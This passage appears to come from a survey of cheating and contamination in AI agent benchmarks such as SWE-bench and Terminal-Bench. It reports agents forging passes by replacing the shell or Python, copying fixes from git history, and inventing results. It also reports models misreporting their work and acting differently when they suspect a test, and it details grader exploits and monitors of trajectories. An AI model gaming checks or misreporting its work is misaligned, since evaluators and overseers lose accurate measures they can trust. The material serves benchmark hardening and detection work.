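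These two tasks account for nine successful runs, or about 2 points of ForgeCode's score. Stein and colleagues also replaced the results of all runs that mentioned the file or "project guidelines" with the same model's results in another scaffold. The score fell to 71.7%, which would have moved the entry from first place to fourteenth. This drop probably overstates the effect of leaked answers, since in many runs the file seemed to contain ordinary advice, such as which software library to install. The true effect could be anywhere between 2 and 10 points.

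### Who put the answers there?

Stein and colleagues accuse ForgeCode's developers of secretly supplying answers. The Terminal-Bench team instead reports, in its notice on leaderboard integrity, that the agent writes the file itself at the start of a run and had several times included a solution it downloaded from the internet. If so, the agent retrieved the answers during the run, although the developers had designed the step that allowed it.

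The published evidence does not fully settle this. The file that Stein and colleagues quote identifies a failed earlier run and its score of zero, which an ordinary solution page probably would not contain. The text could have come from the developers' own test runs or from results someone had posted online.

*Submitter cheating* occurs when the people who submit an entry change the benchmark or give their agent hints about specific tasks. It is a different problem from an agent's misconduct because even an honest agent can get a false score this way, and a different model in the same scaffold would probably benefit too.

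The Terminal-Bench notice names two other agents in such cases:

- **OB-1, from OpenBlock,** ran with altered time limits on the first version of the benchmark. The company said it had not known that this was cheating, and resubmitted. OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions in its program file. The Terminal-Bench team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- **Pilot, from QuantFlow,** received the folder of tests for each task as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this was a leftover from its internal testing code. The team removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.

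QuantFlow's explanation is plausible because developers often give an agent access to tests while building it. The encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as an accident.

None of the submitters needed a flaw in the grader. Fixing every weakness that BenchJack found in Terminal-Bench would not have stopped OpenBlock from storing solutions in its own software.

### Does anyone remove the passes?

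The Terminal-Bench team removed false passes only after the scores had appeared, by giving the affected ForgeCode runs a score of zero. It also announced stricter rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Submitters must provide a trajectory for every successful run, and an AI judge reviews them all. A run with reward hacking, which includes finding the solution online, scores zero. If the submitter has cheated, the team takes down the whole entry and decides case by case whether the organisation may return. Submitters can dispute the judge's findings, and the team promised to publish the judge so that they can check their runs before submitting.

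Other evaluators differ in whether they review trajectories for cheating. AISI reviews trajectories by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of them include a successful cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic based Claude Opus 4.6's near-100% Cybench result on raw pass rates, without reviewing the trajectories. Anthropic did check the same model's BrowseComp runs, so a single company may remove false passes from one score and not from another.

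Results can remain unreliable even when evaluators detect cheating. METR detected cheating more often in its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before, according to the news site Forkast. AISI cites this evaluation as an example of how cheating can delay reliable results or even invalidate them.

The argument that leaderboards are inflated is therefore weakest where it relies on agents finding flaws in graders without being told to look. It is stronger for run-time retrieval, as Cursor's SWE-bench Pro audit showed, because searching the web or a project's history takes no special skill.

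### Does it matter what the agent intended?

Data contamination requires no intent, whereas harness exploitation and run-time retrieval involve an action during the run, such as editing a file or opening a folder. That action affects the score the same way whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

It is often hard to tell what the model understood. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks genuine misunderstanding may explain some of the other cases. Thaman found that models explicitly justified 72% of the exploits for which their reasoning was visible, usually by saying that the shortcut saved time or effort. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a small model, but it invented the accuracy figures and submitted an empty file, explaining that time was limited.

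In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests and used the reference solution inside them. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. This looks more like a misjudgment about what was allowed than an attempt to deceive.

In other runs, the model clearly knew about the rule. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was told not to read the folder's contents. It ran the solution script anyway, reasoning that the instruction did not forbid this. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

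Exploitation is a behavior, so instructions can reduce it, as they did in Dreadnode's tests. But telling a model not to cheat would not remove the Django fix from its memory.

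## How each threat is detected and measured

Researchers can often observe harness exploitation directly, but outsiders usually have to infer contamination from statistics. If an agent forged a test result, the evidence is in the harness code, which is often public, and in the trajectory, which whoever ran the agent can publish. A reviewer can point to the command that forged the result. If a model trained on the Django fix, the evidence is in its training data and weights, which companies rarely let outsiders examine. No command in the trajectory shows that an agent typed the two lines from memory, and an agent that worked them out could have left the same trajectory.

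### Searching for test items in training data

The most direct way to find contamination is an overlap search. A developer cuts each test item into short runs of words or characters and looks for the same runs in the training data. Rewording defeats this search, which is why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most semantic duplicates. The search also raises false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages, but not necessarily the questions or answers.

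SWE-bench has a similar problem because every recent copy of Django contains most of the gold patches for the Django tasks. An overlap search would report a match for nearly all of them. The matches would be correct, but they wouldn't show which fixes the model remembers. Outsiders also have to trust the model developer's search, if the developer publishes one.

A *canary string* is a long random code that benchmark builders put in each of their files and nowhere else. It makes contamination easier to find, because developers can discard any document that contains it, and outsiders can test a finished model by giving it the first half and asking for the rest. If the model completes the string, it has almost certainly trained on a benchmark file or on a page that quotes one. It may have seen the tasks even if it fails, because people who repost them often leave the string out. Canaries also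 don't flag answers that were public before the benchmark existed, such as those in Django's own repository, which has no SWE-bench canary.

*Membership inference* uses only the model's behaviour. In the simplest form, a researcher measures the probability the model assigns to a text, on the theory that models assign unusually high probability to their training data. But some texts are predictable even to a model that was not trained on them. Any model that can write Python would assign high probability to two lines that end a login function early when the password is missing. Some methods therefore compare the text with random alternatives. Others prompt the model to recite a test item or to continue one from its opening words. OpenAI took this much further by questioning three models about SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns. Oren and colleagues point out that these methods do not guarantee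 a limit on how often they would wrongly flag an uncontaminated model.

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues designed a test that does have such a limit. It relies on the order of questions in a benchmark, which usually carries no information. A model that has never seen the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the file may have learned that order.

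The basic version has three steps:

1. Join all the questions in their published order and measure the log probability that the model assigns to the whole text. (This is the logarithm of how likely the model considers it.)
2. Shuffle the questions m times and measure each shuffled text in the same way.
3. Count the shuffled texts that the model finds more probable than the published one. If there are k of them, the p-value is

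p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. A clean model would produce a result this extreme in only about 1 of 100 tests.

This version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small p-value, and the published order has to beat nearly all of them. The improved version cuts the benchmark into r consecutive pieces and shuffles only within each piece. For piece i, it calculates

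sᵢ = log P(piece i in published order) − average of log P(piece i shuffled)

For a clean model, these differences should average out at zero. A standard t-test then checks whether their mean s̄ is reliably above zero, given their standard deviation σ:

t = s̄ / (σ / √r)

Here the model only has to prefer the published order slightly but consistently.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. Further runs showed that a set had to appear about four times to be detected. They then tested several public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination.

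*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test with very different results. It found contamination in every open model it tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. Some of this contamination may be real, but the test's guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. XQuAD, which was among the flagged benchmarks, has several questions on each passage, so even a clean model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together. Oren and colleagues had run into this problem with MMLU, a collection of 57 exam-style tests. Their method flagged 14 of the 57 in two models that could not have seen them, because one was older than MMLU and the other was trained only on medical literature.

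The ordering test is of little use for agent benchmarks. It needs log probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, which many commercial models don't provide. More importantly, it detects only training on the benchmark file itself, with the tasks in order. It would miss a model whose training data included the login fix from Django's repository.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Evaluators can also look for the effect of contamination instead of the training text. If a model does much better on tasks from before its training cutoff than on later ones, memory may explain the gap. Liang and colleagues made this comparison when they asked models which file needed fixing.

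The difficulty is that the newer tasks may simply be harder. One remedy is to run a second model, B, whose training ended before either set of tasks existed. Any drop in B's score must come from difficulty, so the part of model A's drop that memory could explain is roughly

(A on old tasks − A on new tasks) − (B on old tasks − B on new tasks)

If A falls by 12 points and B by 5, subtracting B's drop from A's leaves about 7 points. The comparison works only if B is good enough to pass a reasonable number of tasks, and a model that old may not be. Cutoff dates are also inexact, because developers keep fine-tuning models on newer material after the main training ends.

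Some companies screen their own results for memorisation. Anthropic's screens for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised. The headline scores included these problems, but Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 held when Anthropic excluded them. Deciding what looks suspicious is hard. Good programmers might independently write the same two-line login fix, so a strict screen would discard easy tasks and lower the score for reasons unrelated to memory. A lenient screen could miss the `edit_only` task, where the model needed to remember only one name.

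### Auditing the harness before a run

A weakness in the harness exists whether or not any agent has found it, so auditors can look for it before the benchmark is released. BenchJack does this by reading the harness code and building a working attack. Most other audit tools cover a wider range of defects but report them without building an attack.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions between the four parts of a task (the instructions, the gold answer, the grader and the environment settings). In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instructions specified molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader checked for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

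The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard found after several rounds of human review had missed them. In a second trial, experts had already reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks and revised 17 of them, resolving 24 issues. Five models together identified 83.3% of those issues. An audit of 50 tasks costs less than $15. Many of the defects BenchGuard finds make honest agents fail, so it is better at finding faulty tasks than exploits. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditor, applied to 168 benchmarks, that can also run code and inspect the container, which makes leaks in the harness easier to spot.

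Code alone cannot show whether an exploit affected a score. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that the records benchmarks normally keep were also insufficient to establish this for almost all the attempts it examined. It recommends adding software that records, during the run, whether an attempt reached the calculation of the result. Real runs can also reveal flaws that auditors did not think to look for. One recurring flaw, missing from *BenchShield*'s list of exploits, was that graders loaded an agent's file in a format that can execute code.

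The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Its score is a minimum for how much of the benchmark can be passed without skill. Zhu and colleagues' empty replies, for example, earned 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. But a score of zero is only weak evidence that the harness can't be exploited. An empty patch should never pass a SWE-bench task, yet BenchJack's nine-line patch passed all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

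### Impossible tasks and planted loopholes

Once a benchmark is running, researchers need to know which passes came from cheating. They can avoid judging each case by setting tasks that no agent can pass honestly.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. In the one-off version, a language model alters one expected result. For example, if a function should count certain numbers between 10 and 20 and the correct count is 2, the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. In the conflicting version, the model adds a second test that contradicts an existing one. *ImpossibleBench* excludes any altered SWE-bench task that the original gold patch or an empty patch can still pass. The prompt tells agents to follow the instructions when the tests contradict them, so the pass rate measures how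 often agents cheat.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, gave different answers to repeated calls, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary leaderboards. *ImpossibleBench* lets agents read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, while the standard SWE-bench harness hides the tests. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* cut successful cheating to almost zero. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, and on 1% when instructed to stop and report flawed tests.

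Researchers can plant a loophole that leaves the task solvable but adds a shortcut, then use software to monitor whether agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, which Roth and colleagues later applied to Terminal-Bench. The software misses any shortcut the researchers didn't plant, so the rate it measures is a lower limit on the rate of all cheating in that environment.

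That rate may still be a poor guide to real benchmarks, because a model can recognise an obvious trap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post, the researcher peralice added one line to the prompt of such an environment, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. However, Fable 5.2 did exploit the weak grader of a real Terminal-Bench 4.0 task. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that a model can avoid obvious traps and still exploit accidental flaws.

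The opposite mistake is to count reasonable behaviour as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which a prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program available in its environment in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. The model may have considered the program a permitted tool.

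### Reading the trajectories

Trajectory review can be applied to benchmarks that nobody designed as traps. It is slow work for people, so evaluators increasingly give the first reading to language models. NIST (2025) describes how CAISI's review tool produced the cheating rates reported earlier. Each reviewing model receives

- the full trajectory, including every command and its output;
- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore;
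- the original score and the intended solution, such as the gold patch.

Giving reviewers the gold patch for comparison makes them more likely to notice that an agent copied it. The reviewers report each suspected case with the relevant messages, a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10. They can also mark whether the cheating led directly to a pass, which separates failed attempts to cheat from undeserved passes. The tool averages the confidence of several reviewers, and the published results include cases that averaged at least 5.

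Such reviewers seem to work less well on longer, more complex trajectories. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a model judge highly effective in clear cases on short programming problems, where adding hidden tests helped very little. On *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass is known to be cheating, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

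The hardest of these tests is HackBench, which Li, Jin and colleagues built at Meta (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026). It contains 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research. The median trajectory has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command is part of a hack. The reviewer must list exactly which commands are part of the hack.

In 41 of the trajectories, agents committed the hacks on their own. For the other 128, a language model inserted a hack into a real trajectory and changed the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the result, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

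Li and colleagues score each answer on precision (the share of flagged commands that really belong to the hack) and recall (the share of the hack's commands that the reviewer flagged). They combine the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and average this over all trajectories. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 64.88 out of 100, followed by Meta's own Muse Wonder with 61.47. All the other models scored below 53, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Some flagged many innocent commands, while others missed many hacks.

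F1 here scores the individual commands a reviewer flags, so an F1 of 65 does not mean that the reviewer missed 35% of the cheating runs. If a run has one hacking command and the reviewer flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67, even though the reviewer correctly identified the run as containing a hack. However, Li and colleagues found their natural examples by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen trajectories, so the test probably omits hacks that this model overlooked.

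HackBench also contains no honest trajectories, so it can't measure how often a reviewer accuses an honest agent. That matters a great deal when cheating is rare. If c is the share of runs with cheating, d the share of those that the reviewer detects and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then the share of runs flagged is

c × d + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 7 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It flags about 27 runs, 20 of them honest, and reports a cheating rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 1%. This is why it mattered that people checked every successful case in CAISI's review.

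A model's description of its work can mislead people too. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice at first took the flags for false alarms because the model's description sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

### How many passes were unearned?

In the largest of these reviews, Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks for *unearned passes*, in which an agent received full credit without properly solving the task. They count an unearned pass as a *violation* only if the trajectory shows how the agent gained credit, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grading or was meant to. In one unearned pass that was not a violation, an agent put its tests in a new file although the grading rubric required an existing one, and the grader accepted them.

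A program first scans each trajectory for warning signs, such as searches of the git history. A language model then reads the trajectory and labels the pass. A second model tries to overturn that label, either by finding a violation in a pass that seems honest or by refuting the evidence against a suspicious one. If the two disagree, another model chooses the final label. This changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

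Results on SWE-bench Pro differ greatly between models. The Claude rows start from 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, and the GPT rows start from 104 tasks that both GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed. The newest model in each family passed fewer of them.

| Model | Tasks passed | With a violation | Otherwise unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
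| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 (4%) |

Most of the violations behind these swings were run-time retrieval, usually from the git history, rather than attacks on the grader. Violations were much rarer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the highest rate was 13%, and on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, where it was 4%.

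Luo and colleagues used existing runs, in which access to the internet and the git history may have differed between models, so they do not credit the recent drop to better-behaved models. The human check of the method was also small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories and agreed on 34 when deciding only whether a pass was earned. Their reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was just 0.25 because they gave most trajectories the same label. With the violation category included, they agreed on 31, and the labelling models matched them on all 31, though these are presumably the easier cases.

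An unearned pass does not always inflate a score, since the agent might have solved the task anyway. Fable 5 does seem to have owed a good part of its score to retrieval, because Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13. On these runs, a leaderboard would have ranked the newer model well below the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 tasks, but it could probably have solved some of them without any. GPT-6 Astra had no violations and failed only 8 of the 104 tasks, so it passed at least 63 of those 71. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model, though, so GPT-5.6 Sol might not have managed all 63.

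### Separating the effects with four scores

To measure score inflation, researchers have to run the same agent under different conditions. Han and colleagues did this by blocking Hugging Face, and Cursor did it by hiding the git history and most of the web. By adding fresh tasks to such an experiment, researchers could in principle separate the effects of memory, retrieval and grader exploits.

This invented example uses two sets of tasks and two harnesses. The old tasks were public before the model was trained, and their fixes are online. The fresh tasks are newer than the model and have no published solution. The open harness gives the model access to the web and the git history and has a weak grader. The sealed harness blocks all access to the answers and every attack on the grader.

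| | Open harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 80 | 66 |
| Fresh tasks | 63 | 60 |

If old and fresh tasks are equally difficult and the effects simply add up, each score is a sum:

- Fresh, sealed: skill = 60
- Fresh, open: skill + exploits = 63
- Old, sealed: skill + memory = 66
- Old, open: skill + memory + exploits + retrieval = 80

Of the 80 points on an ordinary leaderboard, 20 would therefore be inflation: 3 from grader exploits, 6 from memory, and the remaining 11 from retrieval.

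If the fresh tasks are 4 points harder than the old ones, the agent would have scored 64 on the old tasks in the sealed harness without any memorised answers, so memory adds only 2 points instead of 6. If the fresh tasks are 6 points harder, memory adds nothing. The other two estimates compare scores in the open and sealed harness on the same tasks, so they stay the same as long as the extra difficulty lowers both fresh scores equally.

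But harder tasks can also lead to more cheating, as Thaman found. If exploits add 3 points on the fresh tasks but would add only 1 on the old ones, retrieval accounts for 13 points rather than 11. The 3 points might instead come from reading documentation, which an open harness also allows.

The assumption that the effects add up is also doubtful, because each task counts only once, even if the agent could pass it in several ways. Suppose the agent can solve 60 of 100 old tasks by skill and passes 20 more in the open harness. Memory alone would be enough for 6 of those 20 and exploits alone for 3, so at least 11 needed retrieval. But the agent might also have been able to look up the answers to the other 9, so retrieval alone could add anywhere from 11 to 20 points, and the four scores can't narrow that range. Memory can also make a lookup easier, so some of the 11 points may depend on both.

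Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimates need many tasks to be precise. With 500 old and 500 fresh tasks, the 6-point estimate for memory has a margin of error of about ±6 points. With only 100 fresh tasks, roughly the size of DeepSWE or ExpertCrowd-SWE, the margin is more than ±10 points. Comparing the open and sealed harnesses is more precise because both use the same tasks, so retrieval and exploits are easier to measure than memory.

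## How each threat is repaired

When someone finds an exploit in a harness, the benchmark's maintainers can fix the code, and evaluators can rerun every model on the repaired version. Maintainers can't repair contamination this way because they don't control the models. A model that has learned the Django login fix will retain it even after the maintainers change or delete the task.

### Why exposure stays in the model

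The model's developer could train a new model without the benchmark's answers, but would have to find every copy and paraphrase of them in the training data and pay for the training again. Bordt and colleagues found that further training can weaken a model's memorization, but it is not a reliable way to remove a particular answer.

Exposure can also spread to other models. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, count a model as contaminated if its developers built it from a contaminated model's weights or trained it on data derived from such a model. They advise evaluators to treat test data as compromised and in need of replacement if a web crawler could have reached it. By that standard, every SWE-bench task is compromised, and the remedies below can only protect tasks that models haven't been exposed to yet.

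### Keeping answers out of training data

The simplest remedy is to use tasks that are newer than the model. Badertdinov and colleagues collect recent GitHub issues automatically for SWE-rebench and run the leaderboard themselves. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that SWE-bench-Live also automates the whole process so that its maintainers can keep adding recent tasks. But a bug fixed in October, though new to a model trained in September, may be in the training data of that model's successor. Maintainers therefore have to keep collecting tasks, and scores from different months are based on different tasks. Careful review makes this worse, because tasks age while engineers check them.

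Private test sets last longer. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, 76 of the 100 tasks are private, and Vrdoljak and colleagues also checked the tasks for close similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. Such tasks are expensive because experts have to write them from scratch. They also leak through use, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send the tasks to the company that runs it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the data stops being unknown the first time this happens, and they advise against testing any model whose company won't exclude the data from training. Since March 2023, OpenAI has promised to exclude data from certain requests, but outsiders can't check such promises.

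Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which remedies fail against it, and argue that keeping the test set private prevents only direct exposure to its questions. The model may still have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later reports of how an event turned out, or on thousands of problems built from the same template. It may also find the answer during the run. Their example is a private genomics benchmark whose questions never leaked but were based on case reports available on the web. A private coding benchmark made from public GitHub fixes would have the same weakness.

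Encryption takes much less work. Jacovi and colleagues suggest publishing test data in a password-protected archive with the password next to it. The password is only meant to stop crawlers, which collect text automatically and are unlikely to enter it. They also recommend a licence that forbids others to repost the data in altered form. These measures may not stop an agent under test from getting at the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it decrypted BrowseComp's. Encryption would not have helped SWE-bench much either, since its answers were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. For this reason, Jacovi and colleagues advise benchmark builders to avoid material that appears online together with its solution, as every task in SWE-bench does.

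Filtering the training data is up to the model's developer. OpenAI asks for strict filtering by canary string, which misses copies without one.

When these measures fail, evaluators can retire the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Retirement stops people from relying on a bad number, but it also ends the series of scores that let them compare old and new models.

### Building a harness that expects attacks

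A harness has to run code that the agent wrote, so its designers should assume that the code may be hostile. Wang and colleagues recommend grading outside the agent's environment. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran the grader in the sandbox that the agent had just used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the danger with a scripted agent that gets full credit without editing any source files, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". The paper's new harness saves the agent's changes as a patch and grades them in a fresh copy of the container, which doesn't include the fake Python program.

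A fresh container would still receive the configuration file that defeated SWE-bench Verified, because that file was part of the submitted patch. The harness therefore also needs to separate the agent's code from the grading. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, runs the agent's code under a user account that can neither write the score nor read the expected outputs. The grader ends all the agent's processes before it computes the score. If the build fails, the time runs out or fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero, so an agent can't pass by stopping the tests. This separation is harder with pytest, which normally loads the tests and the code under test into one process.

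Other protections are simpler:

- **Copying results out:** the grader takes the agent's files out of its environment before reading them, so that the agent's programs can't interfere with the inspection.
- **Keeping answers out of reach:** gold answers, hidden tests and later git history stay off the agent's machine. The repaired WebArena also stops the agent's browser from opening local files, which is how the original exploit read the answers.
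- **Safe parsing:** the grader treats the agent's text as data and never runs it. AgentBench's original exploit stopped working once the grader accepted only plain values, such as numbers and lists, instead of executing whatever it received.
- **Minimal permissions:** the agent has no administrator rights, no access to the software that controls the containers, and no internet connection unless the task needs one.

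### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into 30 yes-or-no checks for benchmark designers to go through before release.

| Area | Checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does grading run outside the agent's container? Are the test files read-only? |
| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader check the format of the agent's output before using it? |
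| Judging models | 5 | Do clear markers separate the agent's answer from the judge's instructions? |
| Scoring | 5 | Do short answers need a near-exact match? Do crashed tasks stay in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does an agent that returns nothing score zero on every task? |
| Permissions | 5 | Does the agent have only the access that the task requires? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has anyone attacked the whole evaluation, from setup to scoring? |

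Some of these checks take minutes. τ-bench would have failed the check on evaluation logic because it gives credit for some empty replies. Other checks require someone to read all the scoring code, consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input, and repeat this whenever the benchmark changes. The checklist barely covers whether correct solutions still pass, which matters when people repair a benchmark.

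### What happened when BenchJack attacked the patches

Wang and colleagues tested whether repairs hold by having a coding agent patch all ten benchmarks against the exploits BenchJack had found. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working. The researchers then had BenchJack attack the patched versions.

| Benchmark | Tasks credited before | After patching and a new attack | How the new attack worked |
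|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 | Put every number up to 999, "yes" and "no" into one answer |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 | Waited three times, then declared the task impossible |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 | Put the configuration file in a subfolder, or replaced Python |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 | Replaced programs that the grading scripts use |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 | Altered a code library that the grader shares with the agent |
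| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 | Hid the attack in an ordinary part of the project |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 | Replaced the shell that runs the tests |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 | Padded its fake programs until they were too large for the clean-up to delete |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 | Matched the hidden test rows to Kaggle's public data |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 | Wrote the score in advance again |

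Only the first four patches in the table cut the hack rate by more than half. A maintainer who tested the patches against only the old exploits would have thought all ten benchmarks were nearly safe.

Terminal-Bench shows why so many patches failed. Its repaired harness printed a secret random code before and after the test output and ignored everything outside the codes. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, and it replaced the shell, the program that carries out commands, with a fake. When the harness ran the tests through the fake shell, the shell skipped them and printed a pass between the two codes.

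Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a patch's success was whether the data the grader reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. Benchmarks that run both in a shared environment need a redesign that moves the grader elsewhere, because the agent can replace or get around each protection added there. SWE-bench Pro's patch went furthest in separating them, with no network access, a read-only folder for the grader's files and a results reader outside the container. The new attack worked only on its Python projects and failed on all 465 tasks in other languages.

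Two of the failures have other explanations. MLE-bench's patch removed the hidden answers from the agent's container, but anyone could still work them out from the data on Kaggle's website. The container's network stayed open so that agents could reach their language models. Allowing only that connection would have blocked this attack. For FrontierSWE, the real containers were unavailable, so the researchers used mostly empty stand-ins. Several grading scripts crashed there before the new protections started, so the result of 17 out of 17 slightly overstates the problem. Where the protections did run, the attack could get around them.

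The researchers repeated the cycle of patching and attacking for the four benchmarks whose patches had worked best. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer gain credit on any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and the hack rates of AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro were below 10%.

A hack rate of zero shows only that this attacker found no more exploits, and Claude Code was both attacker and defender. A harness can also reach a hack rate of zero by failing every agent. One of the OSWorld patches automatically gives a score of zero on tasks where the expected result comes from the virtual computer that the agent uses, so an honest agent fails them too. The patch for SWE-bench Verified rejects any submission that changes certain project settings, which a real bug fix may need to change. The paper gives no scores for honest agents on the patched benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much the repairs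 lower their scores.

Repairing the tests for individual tasks carries the same risk. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, but the gold patch also failed 61.9% of those tests. A second model, acting as judge, often approved tests that didn't work. Rajan therefore runs each new test on both patches and accepts it only if the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

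### SWE-bench Pro, a partial remedy

SWE-bench Pro is a good case for comparing the two kinds of repair because its designers concentrated on contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid training on this code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code, and the designers hold back 858 more to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

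This seems to have helped. OpenAI's memory probe found less contamination in the benchmark, which is partly why OpenAI recommended it in February 2026. But none of these measures protected the harness. BenchJack's exploit passed all 731 public tasks, and agents could copy fixes from the git history or the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

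The Center for AI Safety repaired part of this problem for its own runs. It moves the git history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a new history with a single commit, and restores the original when grading starts. It also blocks five GitHub addresses. These fixes are quick and don't change the tasks, but the original history is still on the agent's machine, and the agent can still reach a copy of the project on any other website.

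Dan and colleagues went further with SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026. They removed the fixes from the git history and let the agent connect only to the model. They did this after a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of those passes had depended on copying.

When the network was closed and they couldn't download a fix, some agents instead edited the stored copies of libraries that their code depended on, or set up a fake source for a library. These changes don't appear in the submitted patch, so grading the patch in a fresh container removes them.

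Repairing the tasks themselves took far more work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that automatic audits had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the task from the new text. In all, 480 of the 731 tasks needed individual repair or removal, and 642 remain. The team then confirmed that the gold patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. BenchJack's patching study has no equivalent check.

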